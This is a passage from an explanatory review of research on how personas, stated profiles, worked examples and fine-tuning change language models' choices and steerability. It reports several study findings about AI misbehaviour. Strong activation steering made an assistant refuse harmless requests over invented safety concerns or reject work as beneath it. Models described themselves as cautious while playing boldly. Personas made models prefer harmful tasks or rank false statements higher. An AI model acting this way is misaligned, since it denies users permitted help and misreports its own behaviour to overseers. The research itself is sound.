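Describing the model as a black person made Llama's replies more understanding but hardly changed those of the other two models, and Ha and colleagues treat the result as specific to Llama. Llama's interpretation score rose by 0.48. Because the classifier rarely gave a score of 1, this means that an additional 24% or so of the 200 replies got the top score, which is too many to attribute to chance. A researcher who had tested only Llama might therefore have reported the effect as a general one.

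Eight of the ten personas changed the emotional reaction score in the same direction in all three models. Only one did so for the interpretation score, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The agreement on emotional reaction may be partly an artefact, because seven of the eight shared changes were decreases from the same "person" baseline. If that prompt produced unusually warm replies in every model, most other personas would appear to lower the score.

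These scores measure the style of a model's replies rather than its choices. A cynical persona that makes a model write coldly to someone in distress might not change whether the model takes Ruth's sure $1,000.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, measured choices in a game of 144 rounds, where a player picks one of six potions to brew and tries to discover its recipe. The 175 human players picked the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. The researchers ran each model 50 times with a plain prompt, with a persona prompt that told it to act as a student taking part in the experiment, and with a request to reason step by step.

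| Chance of repeating the last potion | Plain prompt | Human persona | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The persona had almost no effect on GPT-5, although GPT-5 repeated itself far more than people do and so had plenty of room to change. Gemini already matched the human average, and the persona moved it away from that average. With the persona, Gemini also worked through all six potions in a fixed cycle, completing about 10 cycles per game, compared with 1.6 under the plain prompt and 2 for the human players.

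The reasoning prompt reduced Gemini's repetition as much as the persona did, so the persona's effect may have had little to do with imitating people. The persona was a general instruction to behave like a person and didn't mention a preference for variety or for any kind of potion. It had no effect on GPT-5, but a stated preference still might.

### Attitudes to risk

Stated attitudes to risk have had large effects in recent models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put risk personas into the prompts of frontier models playing a simplified race to develop AI, in which players could act safely or unsafely. In every model tested at all six risk levels, going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe moves, by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points depending on the model.

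A persona can also change choices that shouldn't depend on attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. A risk-averse persona increased average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71. A risk-seeking persona led Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, to overbid by 8.40 on average, while the other models changed less. Testing only the other models would have missed an error this large.

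The clearest comparison of defaults in models from 2026 is in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where each of six models played poker against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between 18% and 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were in between. All six got the same prompt, which described the game as a closed research simulation and told them not to refuse.

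Rong and colleagues then raised the compulsory bets in three steps without giving the players more chips. The share of hands Claude entered fell by about 4.8 percentage points with each step. GPT-5.4's share fell by only 2.3 points, but it cut back more sharply on raising the bet, and Gemini hardly changed. Higher compulsory bets also change which strategy wins, so these differences don't come from risk attitudes alone.

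None of the six models had a risk persona, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to Ruth's profile. It does suggest that a profile made up of circumstances, such as "You have little money left", could affect them very differently.

Ge and colleagues' comparison raises a similar concern about worked examples. When they replaced the stated odds of each gamble with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, the choices of the leading reasoning models changed moderately, but those of the conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models changed a great deal. Worked examples record someone's choices rather than outcomes, but they also require the model to find a pattern that could have been stated in a sentence.

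Direct evidence about worked examples in recent models is scarce. In the closest comparison, the reckless-advice experiment, the same examples had a strong effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and very different effects on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of these studies measures how far each of several 2026 models moves from its default on the same set of risky choices.

### How many models a general claim needs

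The most consistent finding across model families is that explicitly asking a model for a trait moves its choices or answers in the requested direction. This held for the cynical and empathetic personas in three families, for the risk levels in the AI race, and for the cautious and aggressive prompts that Wang and colleagues gave to six small models. The size of the effect varies too much to predict one model's result from another's. Side effects vary even more, as with Llama's interpretation scores, Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids and Gemini's cycles.

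Agreement among a few models is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a fraction q of all models lack an effect. The chance that n randomly chosen models all show it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that the result leaves plausible:

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Share of models that could still lack it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
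| 29 | 10% |

Finding an effect in three models can't establish that most models show it, and treating models as independent draws overstates the evidence. Ge and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between leading models in the same group, and typically 0.6 or less between models in different groups. Ten conversational models therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models would. Testing one model from each developer isn't enough either, since the ordinary and mathematical versions of Qwen 2.5 7B fell into different groups.

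A reasonable minimum for a claim about language models in general is six model families, including both reasoning and conversational models, with at least two sizes in some families. The report should give each model's default preferences and how they shifted, because an average could hide a model that shifted in the opposite direction. Finding the effect in six families would support a claim that it is common, but not a claim that it is universal, which a single well-tested exception would disprove.

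The developer of Ruth's assistant needs to test only the model that will manage her money, and can rerun the same lotteries, with and without her profile, each time a new version replaces it.

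## How training changes a model's response to conditioning

Instruction tuning seems to make a model respond more strongly to stated profiles but learn less well from worked examples. In the questionnaire test by Wang and colleagues, cautious and aggressive prompts moved the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B across a range of 27 points and the base version across only 10. But Sorensen and colleagues, in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that tuned models are often worse than base models at learning from examples of a person's choices.

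Both results can be true, because tuned models have learned to follow instructions such as a profile, while a base model may just continue the profile like any other text. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of what to write, base models produced a valid answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 70% for tuned models. With three examples in the prompt, the base models became much more reliable and produced more distinct valid answers than the tuned models.

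The two tests also differ in that the questionnaire measures how far a model's answers move, while the tests with examples measure whether it predicts a particular person's next answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly by giving base and tuned models the same preferences both as a stated profile and as worked examples.

### What instruction tuning does to learning from examples

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most tasks, the answers varied from person to person, as in surveys. Each prompt described the task and showed some earlier answers, and the model had to predict the next one. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best result, which should have favoured those models. They then repeated the experiment on eight ability tests, where each question has a correct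 answer.

| Type of task | Comparisons | Tuned model more accurate | No significant difference | Tuned model less accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varying answers | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Tests of ability | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

The reported counts in each row add up to one less than the total. Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train these models for.

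Accuracy understates the change, because it ignores how confident a model is. These are the results for Gemma on individual answers to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 earlier answers in the prompt:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Typical probability given to the real answer | 22% | 1.7% | 26% |
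| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |

The middle row converts the average of −ln p back into a probability. The tuned model was right almost as often as the base model, but when it was wrong, it had usually assigned the real answer a probability near zero. This overconfidence matters most when simulating a population, or for an assistant that should ask Ruth when its confidence is low. Raising the sampling temperature could fix some of the overconfidence but not the lost accuracy, since it doesn't change which answer is most probable. Llama's tuning did much less damage of this kind.

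Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or that developers train too heavily on tasks with one right answer. They compared released models, whose training differs in many ways, so they can't identify the cause.

### Spectrum Tuning

Their remedy is to train a model on many small prediction problems in which the answers vary. The procedure has four steps:

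1. Pick one source of answers, such as one person's replies to a survey.
2. Write a description of the source, followed by its questions and answers in random order. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
3. Have the model predict each answer from the text before it, and adjust its weights to make the real answers more probable. Errors on the description and the questions don't count, and neither does an error on the first answer if the description is missing.
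4. Repeat with other sources, and stop after one pass through the data.

The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the person might say. On each later answer, it does better by narrowing that range to fit the person. Because the answers come in random order, the model learns that their order carries no information, and because training stops after one pass, it doesn't memorise them.

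Sorensen and colleagues trained the three base models on about 38,800 of these sequences and tested them on data from other sources. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had a lower average −ln p than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in two, so training mainly improved how well the probabilities matched the answers. The largest drop in accuracy was Llama's, from 42.0% to 33.4% on a task about flights.

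The method also improved the models' use of descriptions. Given only a description of a task, the trained Gemma wrote about 40 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, while the instruction-tuned version wrote 5 or 6. Training also brought the models' predictions of how a population would answer closer to the real distribution in 10 of 21 comparisons and made them less accurate in one.

The trained models perform about as well as base models on tests of general ability, and worse than instruction-tuned models. They also often miss exact requirements such as "in five words". Someone who wants a helpful assistant for Ruth would give up a lot to get better probabilities.

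One experiment suggests that the effects of instruction tuning are largely reversible. On the multiple-choice tasks, the instruction-tuned models' prediction error was 2.62 times that of the Spectrum-tuned models. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models reduced the ratio to 1.08, lower than the 1.19 for base models. The content of the training data also mattered. With equal amounts of data, models trained on varying answers wrote 21.8 distinct valid answers from a description, compared with 12.7 for models trained only on tests of ability.

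### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether training itself weakens steerability. They trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested them during training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday choices written by GPT-4 and checked by students. The choices cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. For example, one choice about uncertainty is between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open.

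The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, treating that side's answer as correct, for a total of twelve runs. They held back every question about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics.

Dierking and colleagues measured each model's default with a neutral prompt. They then told it to follow a principle, such as preferring flexibility, "without exception". A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer under the principle for each side. In a separate recognition test, the model had to say which of the two answers better fitted a principle, not which one it would choose. These are the averages for Llama on questions it hadn't trained on:

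| Result | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed the principle for each side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The starting default is 50% by construction, because the runs include both sides of every dimension.)

The model's default changed early in the first pass through the training data. The effect also carried over to new topics. On questions about work and family, the trained models chose the trained side 99% of the time by default, and Dierking and colleagues could steer them on only 1% of questions.

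The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. Another model rated those answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully matches the requested side. When told to take the side opposite to their training, the Llama models scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after it. They could still argue for a view they almost never picked when given two options. A developer whose assistant writes advice should test it on written advice, since multiple-choice questions may make the damage look far worse than it is for users.

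Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several strengths. The model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% in the gentlest runs and fell below 25% in the strongest. A developer who trains gently can therefore sometimes get the desired default without losing much steerability.

### How a small majority becomes a strong default

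For Llama, Dierking and colleagues also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method fits a reward model to people's choices, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. If there are only two answers, the ideal result is:

log odds after = log odds before + κ × reward gap

The reward gap is how much higher the reward model scores one answer than the other, and κ (β in the paper) sets the strength of the training. When 75% of the training labels favoured certainty over flexibility, the median gap was 0.07. With κ at 10, a gap of that size adds 0.7 to the log odds of choosing certainty, so a model that was evenly split chooses it 67% of the time. With κ at 100, it adds 7, and the model chooses certainty 99.9% of the time, even though only 75% of the labels favoured it.

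Real training gave similar results, though it doesn't follow the formula exactly. At the highest strength, models trained on labels split 75 to 25 chose the majority's side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, they chose it 70% of the time.

In multiple-choice tests, stronger training reduced steerability faster. The pattern was reversed for written answers, where some of the weakest settings produced the least steerable models. At κ = 10, the score for following a principle fell from 6.28 to 4.31, although the default had hardly moved toward the trained side. These models also put only 13% of their probability on the letters A and B. Some of the loss may therefore come from long training on a narrow set of questions, whichever side the answers favour. Training a model for equally long on the same questions, with half of the answers from each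 side, would be a useful control.

### Failing to recognise an answer and refusing to give it

Suppose a model trained to favour planning is told to prefer flexibility but still picks the detailed itinerary. It may no longer recognise which option is flexible, or it may recognise it and refuse to choose it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed a test of whether it could recognise the option that matched the stated preference. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains only a small part of the loss of steerability.

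Another explanation is that training made the model favour planning regardless of the prompt. Suppose the log odds of planning were 3 with a prompt for planning and −3 with a prompt for flexibility. If training adds 8 to both, the log odds become 11 and 5. The instruction still changes them by 6, but the model now favours planning in both cases. The same bias would make it fail the recognition test even if it still knew what flexibility means. The tests can't rule this out because they record only which answer is more probable. The models' ability to argue for the other side in writing supports this explanation.

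A second experiment also weakens the link between recognition and steering. Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on the majority positions of very liberal Democrats on political survey questions, and another on those of very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognise the answers can't explain the loss of steerability.

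Recognition training made the one-sided models steerable again on both datasets. The researchers trained them to identify the answers that fit each side, without any steering prompts. On the cultural questions, steerability rose above its original level, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. On the political questions, it rose to 66% and the default stayed at 90%. The recovery took relatively few updates, which suggests the models had not lost the knowledge they needed.

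The repair has drawbacks and limits. In one of the twelve runs on cultural questions, the share of default answers on the trained side fell to 35%. In another, only 21% of the written answers were usable. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so the models may have learned to respond to that kind of prompt. A test with a differently worded profile, or with worked examples, would show how far the repair extends. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

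### Setting the mix of views directly

Recognition training restores a model's response to instructions, but leaves its default one-sided. Dierking and colleagues propose a different training objective that also controls how often each view appears by default:

reward − (distance from the starting model)/κ − (distance from the target mix)/η

The developer chooses the target mix, such as half the answers from each side, and a smaller η enforces it more strictly. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two views, the ideal result is a weighted average:

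log odds = (1 − w) × log odds from reward training + w × log odds of the target

Here w = κ/(κ + η). Suppose reward training alone would make the model favour planning 99% of the time, while the target is an even split. The model then favours planning 91% of the time if w is 0.5, and 61% if w is 0.9. The extra term changes how often each view appears but not which answers the model prefers within a view, so the model can still favour clear, useful arguments for both.

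A judge model places each answer on the seven-point scale, and training favours the positions that appear too rarely. Dierking and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one run, they rewarded competitive answers while setting a target for answers about hierarchy. Competitive answers rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second run, on indulgence and individualism, showed a smaller improvement.

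This version checks the mix only across all questions, so a model could still be one-sided on each question if it leaned different ways on different questions. Dierking and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability. A balanced default could help simulate a population, but it would help Ruth only if her profile could still move the model away from it.

### Training a model to use someone's choices

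A developer can also train a model to learn from a new user's choices. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this in *FSPO* with few-shot preference optimization. They put several of a user's earlier choices in the prompt, add a new question with two possible responses, and train the model to favour the one the user prefers. Users often disagree about the same kind of question, so the model can't do well by learning what most people like.

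Their main version uses this quantity:

h = ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

π is the probability the model gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, h is ln 4, or 1.39. Training minimises the squared difference between h and a fixed target, so the gap doesn't keep growing. This loss function is called IPO and is closely related to DPO.

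Singh and colleagues needed many users who had each made many choices, so they generated synthetic ones. For general questions, they created 1,500 fictional people from combinations of age, location and gender. Language models wrote varied responses, and a model chose between them for each person. They dropped any choice that changed when they swapped the order of the two responses. If a person's description didn't settle a choice, they had a model pick an answer at random and add a matching detail to the description.

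They trained Llama 3.2 3B on this data and tested it on new people and questions. A judge model compared each response with one from the original model, which knew nothing about the user:

| Method | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, with the model first writing a description of the user | 90.3% |
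| Original model with the true description in the prompt | 90.9% |

Ordinary IPO training produces more than two thirds of FSPO's gain over the original model, so much of that gain may come from better responses in general rather than better use of the users' choices. Having the model write a profile before answering removed most of the remaining gap. But giving the untrained model the true description of the user worked at least as well, which is a good reason to ask users what they want before collecting training data. The test somewhat favours descriptions, because the same descriptions determined the users' choices.

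Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 real people with 11 questions. It won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a model fine-tuned on the synthetic responses, so training on fictional users can produce responses that real people prefer. The trained model might also win with somebody else's choices in its prompt, which would be easy to test, so these results don't show how much of the preference depends on personalization.

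Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a type of model that learns to make predictions from small sets of examples. One network converts each of the user's choices into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists and uses a second network to turn the average into a summary of the user, z. The reward for a response then depends on both the response and z:

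P(choose A over B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Because of the averaging, the method accepts any number of choices and ignores their order. In a version that writes responses, z adjusts the language model's internal activations. The user's choices never appear as text in the prompt, so the method isn't conditioning in the sense used for profiles and worked examples, though it serves the same purpose.

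Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated two types of user from a dataset of scored responses. One type always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. They kept only the pairs of responses on which the two types disagreed. An ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Given ten of a user's choices, their model nearly matched reward models trained separately for each type. They got similar results with a third type of user and with users who valued the qualities to different degrees.

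They also show how much depends on the choice of examples. If the two types would choose the same response, seeing that choice reveals nothing, and guessing the user's type is right half the time. With one example, even an ideal method is therefore wrong at a rate of

(1 − share of pairs on which the types disagree)/2

If the types disagree on a quarter of pairs, the error rate is 37.5%. A model trained on data with 50% disagreement was also noticeably worse at distinguishing users than models trained on data with 75% or 100% disagreement.

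Both methods rely on simulated users who are more consistent than real people. Those of Kobalczyk and colleagues never make a mistake. Singh and colleagues removed ambiguity from their user descriptions, which reduced the uncertainty of the simulated choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. A real person may answer the same question differently next week, so a model trained on perfectly consistent users could give too much weight to a single choice. Keeping some noise in the simulated choices, and testing on repeated answers from real people, would show how serious the problem is.

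### Deciding whether to train

Training is rarely worthwhile for one person whose preferences fit in a short profile. It is more worthwhile when a service has many users, records of their choices, and examples that don't work well in a prompt, because a single round of training can then help with every new user. Training may also be necessary to make a model respond precisely to numbers, as in the lottery study.

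The developer should first measure how well the best prompt does on held-out choices, and how consistently people answer the same questions twice. If the prompt is already close to that consistency, training has little left to gain. The costs include collecting the data, repeating the work for each new model, and possible losses elsewhere. These checks should use the same questions before and after training:

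| Check | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- |
| Default with no profile, in both option orders | The default moves when the training was only meant to improve the use of profiles |
| Profiles for each side, scored separately | One profile loses its effect while the average looks healthy |
| Held-out people and new topics | The gain appears only on familiar ones |
| Another person's profile or choices | The model does just as well with the wrong person's information |
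| Recognition of the answer that fits each profile | The model gives the same answer for both profiles |
| Written answers as well as letters | The results disagree, or more answers are unusable |
| General ability and ordinary instructions | The model gets worse at tasks unrelated to the preference |

The developer should record log odds as well as the most common answer. Suppose further training makes the assistant more cautious, with these probabilities of taking the sure $1,000:

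| Prompt | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No profile | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Gambler's profile | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Profile's effect in log odds | −0.61 | −0.36 |

The model now takes the sure money mainly because training changed its default. The profile has also lost about 40% of its effect, but even at its original strength it would have lowered the probability of taking the sure money only from 0.95 to 0.91. The developer should therefore fix the default first, perhaps by training more gently, and then check whether the profile still needs to be stronger.

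## Telling a changed preference from a followed instruction

Suppose the developer has corrected the default, and Ruth's profile now makes the assistant take the sure $1,000 in nearly every test. At least three processes could produce that result. The profile may have changed how the model ranks the two options. The model may be predicting what a person like Ruth would choose, without changing its own ranking. Or it may be responding to a cue in the prompt about which answer the developer wants.

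Each reading predicts something different about how the model describes itself, how it behaves and what happens in its internal activity:

| Reading | Self-reports | Behaviour | Internal activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed ranking | It describes itself as cautious, and its choices agree | It chooses cautiously even where the wording doesn't point to an answer | The activity that tracks its ordinary choices now favours the sure amount |
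| Prediction of a person | It gives Ruth's answers when speaking as Ruth, and its default answers otherwise | It chooses cautiously for Ruth and boldly for her nephew | Its own ranking stays in place, and a separate prediction of Ruth's choice determines the answer |
| Response to a cue | It repeats the profile's words | It changes only where the wording points to an answer | Activity linked to particular words or quantities determines the answer |

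Asking the model directly won't settle whether its preference changed or it was following an instruction. A researcher could leave the profile in the prompt and ask, "Setting Ruth aside, which would you take?" If the model goes back to the gamble, it may have been predicting Ruth's choice all along, or it may have taken the new question as a cue that the researcher wanted a different answer. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing self-reports with behaviour and by measuring or changing the model's internal activity.

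### Describing a risk-taker and acting like one

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared what four small open-weight models said about risk with what they did. They measured behavior with two games, one played by turning over cards and the other by pumping up a balloon, in which going further brings more reward and more risk of a loss. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires. One asks how willing the respondent is to do various risky things. The other is a general personality test, which they scored for traits that go with risk-taking in people, such as high extraversion and low conscientiousness.

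They tried to change the answers with two kinds of text, and every text had an opposite. Task instructions told the model how to play, for example by flipping as many cards as possible. Descriptions of dispositions did not mention the games. Some described a person who seeks thrills or bets large sums, and others described a broad personality, such as imaginative and outgoing, without mentioning risk.

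The researchers delivered each text both as an ordinary system prompt and as an activation vector, which they built from the text and its opposite, much as Bigelow and colleagues built theirs. With the vector, the text never appeared in the prompt. A prompt may suit a game better than a questionnaire, but the vector is the same intervention in both.

To compare the two kinds of effect, they calculated a behavioural share:

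behavioural share = b/(|b| + |s|)

Here b is the difference in behaviour between a text and its opposite, and s is the same difference in self-reports. The share is 0.5 if both change equally and 1 if only behaviour changes. It is negative if behaviour moves the wrong way. These are the medians:

| Text | Delivered as a prompt | Delivered as a vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions | 0.51 | 0.12 |
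| Descriptions of dispositions | 0.15 | 0.04 |

A prompt describing a bold person mainly changed how the models described themselves. Behaviour's share of the total change was 0.15, so self-reports moved nearly six times as far as behaviour. An instruction about the game changed the models' self-descriptions and their play about equally. A simple change in ranking should have affected both, whichever text produced it.

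The figure of 0.5 has no special meaning by itself, because a questionnaire and a card game use different scales. The gap between 0.51 and 0.15 is more informative, since both kinds of text went through the same measures. A low share doesn't prove that behaviour barely changed. A change of 1.5 in behaviour and 8.5 in self-reports gives a share of 0.15, but so does a change of 0.15 in behaviour and 0.85 in self-reports. The gap also varied between models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the shares for task instructions ranged from 0.09 to 0.50, and the lowest was no higher than some of the shares for descriptions.

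The vectors show more directly how little the descriptions affected play. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors made from descriptions had a clearly larger effect than random vectors in 31 of 40 tests of self-report, but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Prompts typically had effects 11 times as large as those of vectors, so the vectors might have been too weak. But when the researchers made them up to eight times stronger, behaviour changed in only a few cases, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

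Task instructions changed both self-reports and behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues. When the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that represented features such as task wording and large quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with about two thirds of the effect on self-reports. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues, so "Flip as many cards as possible" may work largely by making the model name a bigger number. This strongly supports surface cues as an explanation for the behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) similarly found that some classic psychological effects appeared in models only when the prompt included the experiment's name.

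One reasonable objection, which the researchers acknowledge, is that removing quantity may also remove part of a genuine policy, because players take risks in the card game by naming big numbers. One check would be to ask how many cards to leave face down. A bold player would then give a small number, while a model that had only learned to favor large numbers would give a large one and look cautious.

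The dissociation doesn't rule out a changed preference either. People's appetite for risk also varies from one kind of decision to another, and we don't conclude that they have no preferences. The models may also have been unable to work out how a thrill-seeker would play. Dierking and colleagues found something similar in their one-sided models, which often couldn't recognise the answer they failed to give. Ruth's profile states her threshold in terms of the choice itself, so it is more like a task instruction than a description of a disposition.

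A questionnaire is a poor way to check a profile's effect on a model. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-reports in the opposite direction. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations had the intended result, so that a model could describe itself as cautious while playing more boldly. Prompts may not produce such complete reversals, but the experiment shows that these models' self-reports and behaviour need not agree.

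### A preference signal that changes with the persona

The best evidence that a prompt can change a model's ranking comes from looking for the ranking inside the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. The tasks included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks.

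They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations just after it has read the task. The prompts in this step contained no persona, so the probe learned only from the default assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. The predictions remained accurate for topics missing from the training data. A probe trained on another model's representation of the text did worse.

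Next, they gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and applied the same probe. If the probe detected only what the assistant likes, it should predict each persona's choices about as well as the assistant's own preferences do. The assistant's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the evil persona's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.243. The internal signal had therefore moved toward the evil persona's preferences, although the probe accounted for only about 6% of the variation in them. For all six personas, the probe predicted choices better than the assistant's preferences did.

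The weights in the probe also define a vector, and the researchers used it to steer Gemma's choices. They added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other task. Across the six personas, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 when they subtracted the vector from that task's activations to about 0.95 when they added it. A random vector of the same size had no effect on the default assistant. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing some of the results, so the exact endpoints are less certain than the size of the increase.

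Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector tracks preference or only compliance with the persona. An evil persona amounts to an instruction to prefer harmful tasks, so the signal could just record how well each task fits that instruction. In the test, the model chose between a harmful and a harmless task while they boosted one of the two. If the vector made the model more obedient to its persona, the model with the evil persona should have chosen the harmful task more often, whichever task they boosted. Instead, it chose the boosted task, even when that task was harmless.

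This result rules out a general increase in obedience. It doesn't rule out a narrower version of the objection, in which the vector marks a particular task as the one the prompt calls for. Boosting the harmless task would then make it look like the requested answer. The researchers accept that some explanations involving instructions, or how much a task stands out, remain possible, but they have other evidence against them:

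- Some prompts gave the model conflicting tastes, such as loving maths and finding cheese tedious, and then offered a maths problem about cheese. No instruction settled the choice, but the probe still followed the changes in the model's preferences.
- Versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a character trained into their weights needed no persona in the prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than its own preferences did.
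- Strong steering in one direction made the default assistant refuse harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. In the other direction, it turned down work as beneath it. Neither response complies with what the user asked.

These results are good evidence that the signal in Gemma represents something like how favourable a task is. It is much less clear whether other models work the same way. The vector didn't steer Qwen's choices in this way, and when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, a probe from the ordinary model correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. The shared signal may therefore be limited to prompted personas or to certain models.

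### Is the model only playing Ruth?

A person can act a part without adopting the character's preferences, and a model might do the same with Ruth. The clearest support comes from a study of beliefs, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, in which Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible ether. They used a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the model's activations. Prompts and worked examples made the models speak in character but barely changed what the probe detected as true. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised its score for the historical figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

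If preferences work like these beliefs, the model's own ranking should persist when it adopts a persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for this lasting influence by applying probes trained on one persona to another and checking whose preferences the errors resembled. The errors leaned toward the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on. Beyond that, they resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. The study therefore found no sign that the assistant's ranking had a special influence on the other personas, though a linear probe could miss one.

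The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an actor can keep track of the facts while wanting what the character wants. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe normally scored true statements above false ones, but the order reversed when they told Gemma it was a compulsive liar. Gemma could still have represented which statements were true while ranking the false ones as better things to say.

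The first two readings are also hard to separate because the model may have no ranking of its own. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises Jacob Andreas's 2022 argument that a model trained on human text learns to represent the people who wrote it, and that a prompt selects one of them. If the assistant is one more such character, as Marks and colleagues argue, the default choice is itself a prediction of what a helpful assistant would do. Ruth's profile would then replace one character's ranking with another's. Gilg's results fit this account well, since several characters seem to share the same mechanisms.

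### Judging by the pattern of choices

Some philosophers would say that the search for a hidden ranking is a mistake. Eric Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in what someone says and does, whatever produces them. Applied to preferences, this would mean that a model has cautious preferences if it reliably chooses as a cautious person would across a wide range of decisions. The view is appealing because people judge one another's preferences in much the same way.

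Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how stable such patterns are. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and 100 others to test the estimates:

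log odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is A's advantage on attribute i, βᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ is any tendency to choose A regardless of its attributes. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 0.8, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log odds of choosing A are 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the model chooses A 67% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the inferred driver.

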